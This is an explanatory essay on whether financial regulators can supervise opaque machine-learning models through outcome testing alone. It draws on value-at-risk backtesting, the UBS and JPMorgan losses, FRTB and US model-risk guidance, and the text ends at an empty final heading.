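# Whether Financial Regulators Can Oversee AI by Testing It, Without Understanding How It Works

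## What supervisors ask of a model and what is in dispute

Banks and insurers use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what premium to charge and how much capital to hold against losses. A supervisor, the public authority that examines these firms and enforces the rules on them, has to judge whether the models are fit for that work. A traditional credit score is easy to read because it adds up points for factors such as income and the age of an account. Machine-learning models derive their rules from many past cases, and often nobody can read those rules in the same way. Regulators, firms and researchers disagree about how much this matters if somebody tests what the models do.

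The American credit-scoring company FICO (2018) published a drawing of one such model, which it had tried out alongside its ordinary score. The model combines the predictions of 10,000 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. One tree in the drawing sorts borrowers by whether they use more than 79% of their available credit, then by the age of the account or the size of the balance, and gives each borrower one of four risk figures between 1.1% and 9.1%. That tree is easy to follow, but the score depends on all 10,000. Osterrieder, in teaching slides, puts the number of inputs to machine-learning scores in the hundreds and describes such scores as difficult to explain or audit. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in lending, says that even the programmer may not understand how the finished model works.

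Suppose a supervisor cannot see inside this model but has its output for every applicant of the past five years and the repayment records of those who got loans. The supervisor can check whether about 5% of borrowers defaulted among those the model gave a 5% risk of default. It can also compare the model's errors with those of the older score, and approval rates for men with those for women. If the lender lets it run the model, it can invent two applicants who differ only in income and see how much the score changes.

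The supervisor cannot learn everything from these tests. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so the supervisor cannot tell how many of them would have paid. If the five years contained no recession, the results give no direct evidence of how the model performs in one. The tests also cover a tiny share of the possible cases, since 300 inputs that could each take only two values would allow about 2 × 10^90 different applicants. The old points table has just as many possible applicants, but an extra year on the account adds the same points whatever the other answers are, so a reader who knows the table knows how every possible applicant will be scored. The trees offer no such guarantee, because the effect of one input can depend on many others.

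### Model risk, interpretability and explainability

Supervisors treat these problems as model risk, the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. They look for it in two broad ways. In outcome testing, they judge a model by its outputs and their results, without examining how it produces those outputs. Backtesting is a form of outcome testing that compares past forecasts with what then happened. In a review of conceptual soundness, they examine the model's design, theory, assumptions and data, regardless of its past results.

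*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an organisation that central banks own), distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is the extent to which a person can learn why the model produced a given output, even if the inner workings stay opaque. On these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but not the reverse, and both are matters of degree. However, the American standards institute NIST uses the two words nearly the other way round, and many academics treat them as synonyms.

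A single decision tree is interpretable, but for the 10,000-tree score a lender must rely on a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate technique produces afterwards. SHAP, one of the most common techniques, takes the difference between one applicant's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, calculated over every order in which the inputs could be added. A motorist might learn, for example, that driving history had a 40% influence on a premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

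A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. If a bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000, the explanation might be that £45,000 would have been enough.

In their general form, both techniques run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and record the outputs. This makes them closer to testing than their name suggests, and their explanations can misrepresent what the model computes.

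### Three kinds of sandbox

Much of the case for testing rests on sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try out products under set conditions. The term is used for arrangements that produce very different evidence.

In a test environment with artificial data, the firm runs its model on invented customers, so the results do not affect anyone's loan. The test can reveal crashes, gross errors and unequal treatment of any group that the data's creators included. It cannot show how real borrowers repay, because the repayments in the data are also invented.

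Controlled release with all rules in force means using the model on a limited number of real cases, under supervision, before general use. Lenders have done something similar voluntarily. The lender Elevate introduced its AI credit models to 1% of potential borrowers, checked the results and then widened the group, according to American Banker's *Is AI making credit scores better or more confusing*. Such a trial provides real but limited evidence. If a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year uses a new model for 1,000 of them, and 3% of borrowers normally default, it expects 30 defaults, but chance alone will often produce anything from 19 to 41. A model that raised the true default rate to 4% would still produce a number in that range about half the time. For a minority that makes up a tenth of borrowers, the expected number of defaults is only three. Loans also take months or years to go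 bad, so a short trial may end before the defaults occur.

Some controlled releases also exempt the firm from certain rules. The supervisor learns how the product performs when those rules do not apply, and the customers in the trial bear the risk. If the waived rule is a duty to give reasons, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because customers who do not know why a lender refused them have little basis for a complaint.

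The British conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), runs a Supercharged Sandbox for experiments and a separate scheme called AI Live Testing. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws examples of good practice from both. A firm that has "been through the sandbox" may therefore have shown a lot about its model or only a little.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim for testing is that supervisors don't need to understand how a model works if its outputs are good enough over enough cases. The weak claim is that testing can replace understanding for some uses.

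Researchers from the FCA and the Bank of England state the weak form well in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019). They had trained a model of many combined decision trees on mortgage data to predict which borrowers would fall into arrears. It predicted well, but nobody could easily explain its results. They used an explainability algorithm to identify the factors behind individual predictions, then a second, simpler model to show why some mortgages counted as high-risk, while the complex model still made the predictions. They therefore argued for "sufficient interpretability", meaning a grasp of a decision's main drivers (explainability, in the BIS paper's terms), and they thought the right amount would vary with the decision and the person asking. Someone whose office has AI-controlled heating, for example, mostly cares whether the office is warm. Medicine offers a weightier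 precedent. Nobody has a definitive account of how some successful drugs work, but doctors prescribe them because rigorous trials show that they work. Human loan officers also cannot fully explain their decisions.

The comparison with drugs is good, but it depends on features of drug trials that lending often lacks. A trial assigns treatment at random and compares patients with a control group, whereas a lender sees repayments only from the people it chose to lend to. Borrowers also change their behaviour when they learn what raises their score, and the economy changes around them, while a drug's approval does not change the body's chemistry. The comparison with a loan officer is limited too, because an officer's odd habits affect only that officer's customers, but a fault in a model affects every applicant at once.

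A single supervisory duty that testing cannot fulfil would refute the strong claim. The weak claim is much harder to refute because it covers only some uses, but it settles little until someone specifies which ones, and most of the practical argument is about that. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow some poorly explained models, subject to conditions. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) records firms' complaints that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation are slowing the introduction of AI, as well as their calls for new supervisory expectations on testing and outcomes.

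### What understanding is for

Whether testing can replace understanding depends on what the understanding is for. Five purposes come up repeatedly: predicting how a model will behave in new conditions, finding and fixing faults, detecting discrimination, giving customers reasons for decisions, and holding someone accountable.

The oldest worry is that a model's predictions will be unreliable. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, objected that a black box that a bank's own staff did not understand well gave no confidence in its estimates of default. For example, a model fitted during a long rise in house prices may treat very large mortgages as harmless, and its record will look excellent until prices fall. Someone who can see that the model relies on this pattern can object before then. The FCA and Bank of England researchers likewise write that some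 interpretability helps to ensure that predictions make economic sense and do not rest on statistical quirks. A supervisor can instead use harsher tests, such as invented recessions, but someone has to think of a scenario that would expose the flaw.

A test may show that the score misjudges self-employed borrowers without showing whether the fault comes from bad data, one misleading input or an interaction among twenty inputs. The lender can still retrain the model and test it again, or go back to the old score, but it cannot be sure whether the error is gone or has moved to a group that nobody tested.

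Outcome testing looks strongest at detecting discrimination. Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between protected groups produced by a rule neutral on its face. Comparing approval rates measures it directly, provided the lender knows which applicants belong to which group, whereas an inspector reading 10,000 decision trees might well miss it. But the comparison does not show what causes the difference. An input may predict default for everyone alike, or it may partly stand in for race, as a postcode can, and a supervisor deciding whether the difference is justified will want to know which.

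Giving a customer reasons requires an explanation of a single decision. The fact that a model is right about 95% of applicants is not a reason to refuse a particular one, and a refused borrower would gain little from seeing the model's decision trees. The FCA and Bank of England researchers suggest that such a borrower wants a short summary of what raised the estimated risk and what would have to change next time. A post hoc technique may or may not explain the decision truthfully. FinRegLab describes the trade-off for lenders: machine-learning models can approve more people who will repay and fewer who will not, but the complexity that makes this possible also makes it harder to say why the model assessed an applicant as it did.

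A law could make a named manager answer for a model's results without requiring anyone to understand the model. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, come close to proposing this. They doubt that external supervision will be effective against the black-box problem and would rely on rules of personal responsibility, so that managers could not defend themselves by blaming the model. Yet they would also require three internal controls: explainability, due diligence on AI systems, and committees to review them. It is hard to see how a manager could exercise due care over a model that nobody in the firm can explain at all, though thorough testing and the ability to switch it off would give the manager some control.

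### How well firms understand their own AI

In October 2026 the two British authorities published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It received answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for systems from outside suppliers, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. Outside suppliers' share of the systems that firms rate as most important had risen from 35% in 2024 to 53%. Applying model-risk principles to vendors' models was a governance difficulty for 54% of respondents.

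In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used. The two figures can't be used to infer a trend because the questions and the firms differ. "Deep knowledge" is also the firms' own description. A bank may know exactly what data went into its model and why it chose the design, and still not understand how the model reached a particular prediction.

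DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of firms that completed the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. These figures should worry people who would rely on testing. They do not show whether the firms that know least about their models monitor them most closely. A vendor's assurance does not give a bank an understanding of the model or a test of its own.

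Supervisors worldwide appear to be more concerned about opaque AI than the firms they supervise. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Of the regulators, 79% called explainability and interpretability important or critical to their objectives. Opacity was among the top risks of AI for 56% of regulators but only 37% of financial firms, the widest gap on any risk in the comparison. Half the firms used some explainability method; the rest did not or were unsure. The Cambridge researchers suggest that firms may care less about tracing a model's logic when they trust its outputs, which is roughly the weak claim applied in practice.

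The BIS, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA are developing Project Noor, a prototype that supervisors could use to examine banks' models themselves instead of trusting the banks' explanations. Participants in the project's workshops reported that explanation methods are in use but follow no common standard, so supervisors have no agreed way to compare two banks' explanations of similar models.

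## Backtesting of banks' trading-risk models since 1996

For almost thirty years, bank supervisors have relied on an outcome test of the models banks use to estimate how much they could lose on trading. The test requires only the model's forecasts and the bank's daily profits and losses.

The forecast, called value at risk, estimates the loss that a set of positions should not exceed over a given period, at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value at risk is £10 million at 99%, the bank expects to lose less than £10 million on 99 trading days out of 100. The figure does not estimate the size of the loss on the remaining day, which could be £11 million or £1 billion.

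In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard method for calculating how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. The banks asked to use their own models instead, and in April 1995, according to its overview of the reform, the Committee proposed letting them. A bank that calculates its own capital requirement has a reason to prefer a model with low risk estimates. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) introduced a check on this incentive.

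### How the 1996 rule works

At the end of each day, the bank uses its model to estimate the one-day value at risk of its positions. It compares this estimate with the next day's result, and a loss larger than the estimate counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions from the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A model that correctly estimates value at risk at the 99% level should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

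The capital requirement uses a ten-day value at risk, but the Committee chose one-day forecasts for the test because a trading bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Even one-day results can mislead, because fee income may hide a trading loss, and a trade made at noon may cause a loss that the previous evening's forecast did not cover. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed.

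Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, where the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red. The bank's capital requirement is its ten-day value at risk times a multiplier, which is 3 in the green zone. The multiplier rises to 3.40 at five exceptions, 3.50 at six, 3.65 at seven, 3.75 at eight, 3.85 at nine and 4 at ten or more. A bank with a ten-day value at risk of £50 million would need £150 million of capital in the green zone, £170 million after five exceptions and £200 million in the red zone.

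The Committee based these additions on the size of the model error that each number of exceptions suggests. Five exceptions in 250 days correspond to a model that covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, and three times 1.14 is roughly 3.4. Trading losses often have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so the correct addition may be larger.

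### What 250 days can show

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each count. If the probability of an exception is $p$ on every day, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ exceptions is

$$P(k)=\binom{250}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{250-k}$$

For a correct model, the daily chance of an exception, $p$, is 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions in 250 trading days is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1%. The chance of four or fewer is 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance that a correct model shows five or more exceptions and lands outside the green zone by chance. For a model that covers only 98% of days, $p$ is 0.02, and the chance of four or fewer exceptions is 43.9%. The figures for other models follow from the probabilities that the Committee published with the rule.

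| Days the model truly covers | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test is good at finding large errors but often misses smaller ones. A model that covers 95% of days, instead of the intended 99%, lands in the green zone about once in 200 years of testing. By the Committee's own figures, a model that covers 98% of days lands there 43.9% of the time, though it understates value at risk by about 12% under a normal distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the Committee's statement that accepting every model in the green zone carries only a small risk of accepting a bad one.

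A stricter threshold would catch more inaccurate models but also reject more correct ones. If three exceptions were enough to fail a model, only 12.2% of models with 98% coverage would pass, but 45.7% of correct models would fail. Reducing both errors at once requires more data. To hold each to about 5%, a supervisor would need roughly 1,500 trading days, or six years, during which neither the model nor the market changed much. Trading models are also easier to test than lending models, because each forecast can be checked within a day.

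The calculation treats 250 days as 250 separate trials, but they may provide less information than that because exceptions tend to come in runs. A shock that makes markets more volatile can push losses over the forecast for days in a row. The Committee recognised that ten exceptions might all have one cause, and allowed supervisors to be lenient after a major market shift, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

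In the yellow zone, the rule is also no longer purely a test of outcomes. To avoid the extra capital, the bank has the burden of proving that its model is "fundamentally sound". The Committee suggested running separate backtests for different parts of the trading business, to trace a problem to its source, and explaining every exception. An exception might result from chance, unexpected volatility, or a calculation mistake, such as the Committee's example of a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. Each of these adds one exception to the count, so someone has to examine the model to tell them apart.

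### UBS in 2007

The financial crisis exposed a weakness that more data of the same kind would not have fixed. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) attributes $21.7 billion of this to super senior CDOs. A CDO, or collateralised debt obligation, is a security backed by a pool of other debts, in this case largely bonds that depended on American subprime mortgages. Its super senior slice loses money only after all the slices below it have been wiped out. UBS held about $50 billion of these super senior slices when the crisis began.

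The slices had the top credit rating, AAA, and UBS treated them as having no effect on value at risk. They therefore did not appear in its main risk reports and required little capital. They could not cause an exception while their price held steady, so a backtest would have looked much the same whether the bank held $5 billion of them or $50 billion. Exceptions could appear only once prices fell, when the bank already had the losses.

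The penalty in the 1996 rule would not have helped much either. It raises the multiplier from three to four, but when a position's value at risk is close to zero, a one-third increase adds very little capital. The count also does not reflect the size of each loss. The Committee said losses far above the forecast were of greater concern, but left supervisors to decide how to respond.

Someone who examined the model's assumptions could have found the flaw before the losses came. When mortgages default, the lower slices of a CDO can be wiped out quickly, leaving the top slice exposed, so its AAA rating is quite different from a company's. UBS's internal auditors raised this point while analysing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, one of the bank's investment units. A risk committee asked for a deeper analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis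 had begun.

Still, the UBS case is weaker evidence for inspection than it seems. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the rating agencies had not allowed for the danger in their ratings, almost every other large firm in the market made the same errors, and supervisors also missed the risks. UBS had rejected harsher settings for its risk simulations because it considered them unrealistic. Inspectors who shared the assumption that a AAA rating meant safety would have read the model and approved it.

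### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase miscalculated its trading risk in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. In January, the office's value at risk had risen enough to push the whole bank over its limit. At the end of the month, the bank gave the office a new model, which cut its reported value at risk by about half, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the staff of a US Senate subcommittee. This put the office back within its limits while its traders were still adding to the portfolio.

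According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, the bank's management task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that one formula contained an error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the spreadsheet gave a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement it affected and made the markets look half as volatile. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in value at risk came from this error, because it did not know whether every instrument was affected.

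In May 2012, heavy losses in the portfolio led a member of the bank's model review group to examine the software that fed the calculation. The reviewer discovered that the software was not using the method the group had approved. The bank went back to the old model and then found the wrong divisor in further checks. Under the old model, the office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $129 million, compared with the $67 million the bank had reported in April.

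The same review group had approved the model in January. It knew that staff entered data by hand and that this made mistakes more likely, but it required only limited backtesting and did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, adds that the reviewers considered whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that it came from the office whose risk it would make look smaller.

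A thorough backtest would probably have caught an error of this size. If value at risk is half what it should be, and results follow a normal distribution, losses exceed the forecast on about 12% of days, or about 31 times a year. The fifth of these exceptions would come after about 40 trading days on average, and the new model was in use for about 70. But this calculation assumes that daily results are reported honestly, and JPMorgan's were not. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, the Senate report found that managers had pressed traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months. The regulatory backtest also covers a bank's trading as a whole, so profits in other offices can hide one office's exceptions.

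Defenders of backtesting can reply that the measurements gave enough warning and that supervisors were slow to act on it. The JPMorgan case partly supports this. According to Mother Jones, the bank's reports to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, showed hundreds of breaches of its risk limits. Officials told a Senate hearing that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new way of measuring risk should have been a red flag. Breaches of limits are not backtesting exceptions, but both are numerical warnings that a supervisor can read without understanding the model. The argument fails for UBS before August 2007, because the dangerous positions barely registered in value at risk and so gave supervisors no warning.

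### A test of whether the model tracks the trading desk

After the crisis, the Basel Committee rewrote its rules for trading risk as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which it adopted in January 2016 and finalized in January 2019. Capital under the new rules depends on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so it partly reflects the size of extreme losses. Banks must still backtest using value at risk, both for each trading desk and for the bank as a whole. To use a model, a desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test.

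For this test, the bank calculates each desk's daily profit or loss twice with positions held constant, once using the full pricing systems behind its accounts and once using the simpler set of prices and rates in the risk model. The test then compares the two series over 250 days. A desk passes if the correlation between their rankings of the days from best to worst is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. A desk that does neither may keep its model but needs extra capital.

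A risk model that leaves out the difference in yield between company and government bonds may produce no exceptions in a calm year. But even on ordinary days, the desk's bonds will gain or lose value for reasons the model ignores, so the daily gains and losses calculated by the model will differ from the desk's. The attribution test compares the two across all 250 days, while backtesting depends mostly on the two or three worst. The attribution test is closer to a review of conceptual soundness because it can reveal that a model omits something important before the omission costs money.

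This test also has a weakness, because it compares one of the bank's calculations with another. At UBS, the traders, the staff who valued the positions and those who controlled the risk all misjudged the super senior slices. If the bank's pricing and risk models had shared that mistake, the two series could have agreed perfectly. For securitisations such as CDOs, the new rules avoid this problem by not allowing banks to use their own models.

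The attribution test also raises false alarms. A desk that hedges closely has a small net profit or loss, so trivial pricing differences can dominate the comparison. The European Commission writes in the explanation to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) that several desks had trouble passing the test, even where their failures did not necessarily come from faults in the model. The EU will apply the new trading rules from January 2027, but until the end of 2029 it will use the attribution test only for monitoring, so failing it will have no direct effect on capital.

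Canada and Japan already apply the FRTB. Britain plans to introduce the standard method in 2027 and internal models in 2028. *FRTB regulation* (Pithia and Lagan) reports that Britain's proposals lengthen the period in which the attribution test is used only for monitoring. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 that departs from the Basel standard and sets no starting date. The test may change again in the EU. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the European Banking Authority discussed revisions at a workshop in October and could publish recommendations before the end of 2026.

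Many banks may never take the test. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, both chose the standard method over their own models (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The EU's temporary relief has done little to change European banks' minds (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*), and risk managers expect even a broader reform to bring only a few more desks back to internal models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). A bank on the standard method calculates its capital with the regulators' formula, so its supervisor no longer has to decide whether to trust the bank's own model for that purpose.

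## United States guidance on model risk from 2011 to 2026

Backtesting of value at risk covers only trading, but banks also use models to approve loans, value assets and spot money laundering. From 2011 to 2026, American supervisors applied one document to nearly all bank models, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number; its OCC number was Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

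The 2011 guidance called for both testing and understanding. Banks were to validate each model, or check that it performed as intended, by evaluating its conceptual soundness, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual results. This comparison, called outcomes analysis, included backtesting.

### One credit model under the three parts

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the chance that an applicant for a car loan will default within two years. The developers used data on loans made in branches, and the bank now wants to use the model for online applications too.

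To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator reads the developers' documents and asks why they chose this method and these inputs, and what alternatives they compared. The validator also asks whether branch customers resemble online applicants closely enough for the data to be relevant. The validator then performs sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and checking that the output stays within an expected range. If an applicant's use of available credit rises from 79% to 80% and the estimated risk jumps from 4% to 9%, the model may be unstable. The validator also tries extreme values and changes several inputs together to look for unexpected interactions. The validator can run all these tests without seeing inside the model, but needs some idea of what a sensible answer would be.

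Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins to use the model. The validator checks that the input data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. When loan officers overrule the model, the validator looks at how those loans turn out. If officers approve many applicants whom the model would have refused, and most of them repay, the model probably needs revision. The bank also benchmarks the model by comparing its estimates with those from another source, such as a credit bureau's score. A large difference calls for investigation. Close agreement is reassuring, but the agencies warned against taking too much comfort from it.

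For outcomes analysis, the validator has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. Suppose the model predicted that 400 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 520 did. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 40, so the model has underestimated the risk. It may still rank borrowers correctly, with most defaults among those it rated worst. That could be good enough for a bank that uses the model only to pick the safest applicants, but a bank that uses it to set interest rates is charging too little. This is one reason the agencies wanted a range of tests. They also wanted the bank to find out whether a discrepancy came from a missing factor, a wrong assumption or chance.

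The bank could lend on a bad model for two years before finding out, so the agencies also asked for early-warning measures. For example, the bank might compare missed payments in the first three months with the record of the loans used to build the model. If 1% of the original borrowers missed a payment that early, and 1.6% of 5,000 new borrowers do, the bank has 80 cases where it expected 50. It can start investigating before it knows how many of the 80 will default.

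### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The agencies thought this depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of car loans has little incentive to find faults. A competent analyst may notice that online applicants differ from branch customers but lack the standing to delay the model's launch.

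According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and may wrongly believe the model is low-risk because decisions based on it have turned out well.

The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan approved a faulty value-at-risk model in January 2012. The agencies had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. They had also advised banks that adjust a model to test the forecasts of the old and new versions against actual results. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the spreadsheet model without making that comparison. The case shows that a sound standard achieves little when reviewers do not follow it. It also gives supporters of outcome testing a fair point, since a conceptual review depends heavily on the independence and care of the reviewers. Counting losses depends on them less, though the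 losses must still be reported honestly.

### Models bought from vendors

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may keep the code secret. The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to these models as to those banks built themselves, but the agencies accepted that a bank without full access to the code might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

If the bank had bought its car-loan model, it could take one applicant and vary the inputs one at a time. With 300 inputs and five values for each, that takes 1,500 runs. Testing every pair of inputs takes about 1.1 million runs, and every group of three about 557 million. A computer can do this for one applicant, but somebody still has to decide which results are unreasonable. Benchmarking against the bank's older score takes much less work, but if both models were trained on the same years of lending, they may make the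 same mistakes.

This allowance supports the weak claim for testing, because for fifteen years American supervisors accepted testing as a partial substitute for inspection. They did not accept tests alone, and expected banks to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, data and limitations, check that the data suited their own customers, and keep comparing the model's forecasts with their own results. Banks also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

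The allowance also dealt with secrecy, which is a different problem from complexity. A vendor's developers may understand a model that the buyer cannot see. A bank may be unable to follow a scoring model with 10,000 decision trees even if it owns all the code.

### What the OCC said about explainability in 2021

The 2011 guidance did not mention AI. The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management*, discussed AI and treated explainability as part of conceptual soundness. The OCC acknowledged that some AI models are hard to evaluate because their theory and logic may not be transparent. The explanation a bank needed depended on how it used the model and how risky that use was. For important decisions such as credit underwriting, the OCC expected a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions", as well as validation that the model worked as intended.

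The OCC did not ban opaque models. It told examiners to discuss with managers how the bank had tried to understand its models, what limitations it had found and what other controls it used to compensate. The OCC did not specify whether a post hoc explanation would count as a thorough understanding. It advised banks not to take vendors' validation reports at face value. Michael Hsu, then the OCC's acting head, has since proposed relying on repair instead of interpretation for language models.

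The handbook also explained that ordinary backtesting often fails for models that flag possible money laundering. Nobody knows how many suspicious payments there really were, so a bank can instead check how many of the flagged payments deserve a report to the authorities, then sample the unflagged ones for misses. If reviewers check 1,000 out of 1 million unflagged payments and find nothing suspicious, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.3% of the unflagged payments are suspicious, so the model may still have missed nearly 3,000.

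### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the 2021 handbook. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new guidance as more principles-based in *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026).

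The agencies kept effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but loosened the review of conceptual soundness. They still expect banks to assess a model's design, assumptions and data, but now say that examining a model's theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. In 2011 they discussed benchmarking mainly as part of ongoing monitoring. A bank whose credit-scoring model has 10,000 decision trees can now argue that agreement with another model helps to show conceptual soundness, though such agreement shows only that the models produce similar outputs. The agencies did not define interpretability measures, so a bank might offer post hoc explanations such as SHAP results.

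When the OCC withdrew the handbook, it also dropped its expectation that banks thoroughly understand how a credit model reaches its conclusions. The new guidance instead links effective use of a model to a clear understanding of its limitations. Testing can more easily provide that kind of understanding, because it can show where a model fails without showing why.

For vendor models, the agencies dropped the sentence allowing banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sound practice now includes understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, data and performance, even though the bank may not receive the code or the method. This apparently stricter wording may make little practical difference, because banks can now use benchmarking when assessing conceptual soundness itself.

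Banks also have more freedom over timing. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no interval. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with safeguards such as limits on how the model is used or closer monitoring. This resembles a controlled release, except that the bank sets the conditions.

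The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's value-at-risk calculation would still qualify because it rested on statistical theory. But the faulty formula in it was a simple division in a spreadsheet, and a bank that applied the exclusion carelessly could leave such a formula unchecked.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or go beyond traditional community banking.

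The current guidance is not binding on any bank, whatever its size. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". The agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. To criticise a bank for an unvalidated credit model, an examiner therefore has to show that the weakness led to one of these, not just that the bank departed from the guidance. This is probably hardest while the model's results still look good, when an outcome test would not show a problem either.

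Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

### Generative and agentic AI

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to decide on suitable controls. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as those that use machine learning to produce credit scores. A language model that summarises an applicant's bank statements for a loan officer is outside it, even if the summary affects the lending decision as much as a credit score does.

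*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that the exclusion leaves bankers to settle many concerns about AI themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps.

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk and particularly on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

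### What examiners have asked since mid-2026

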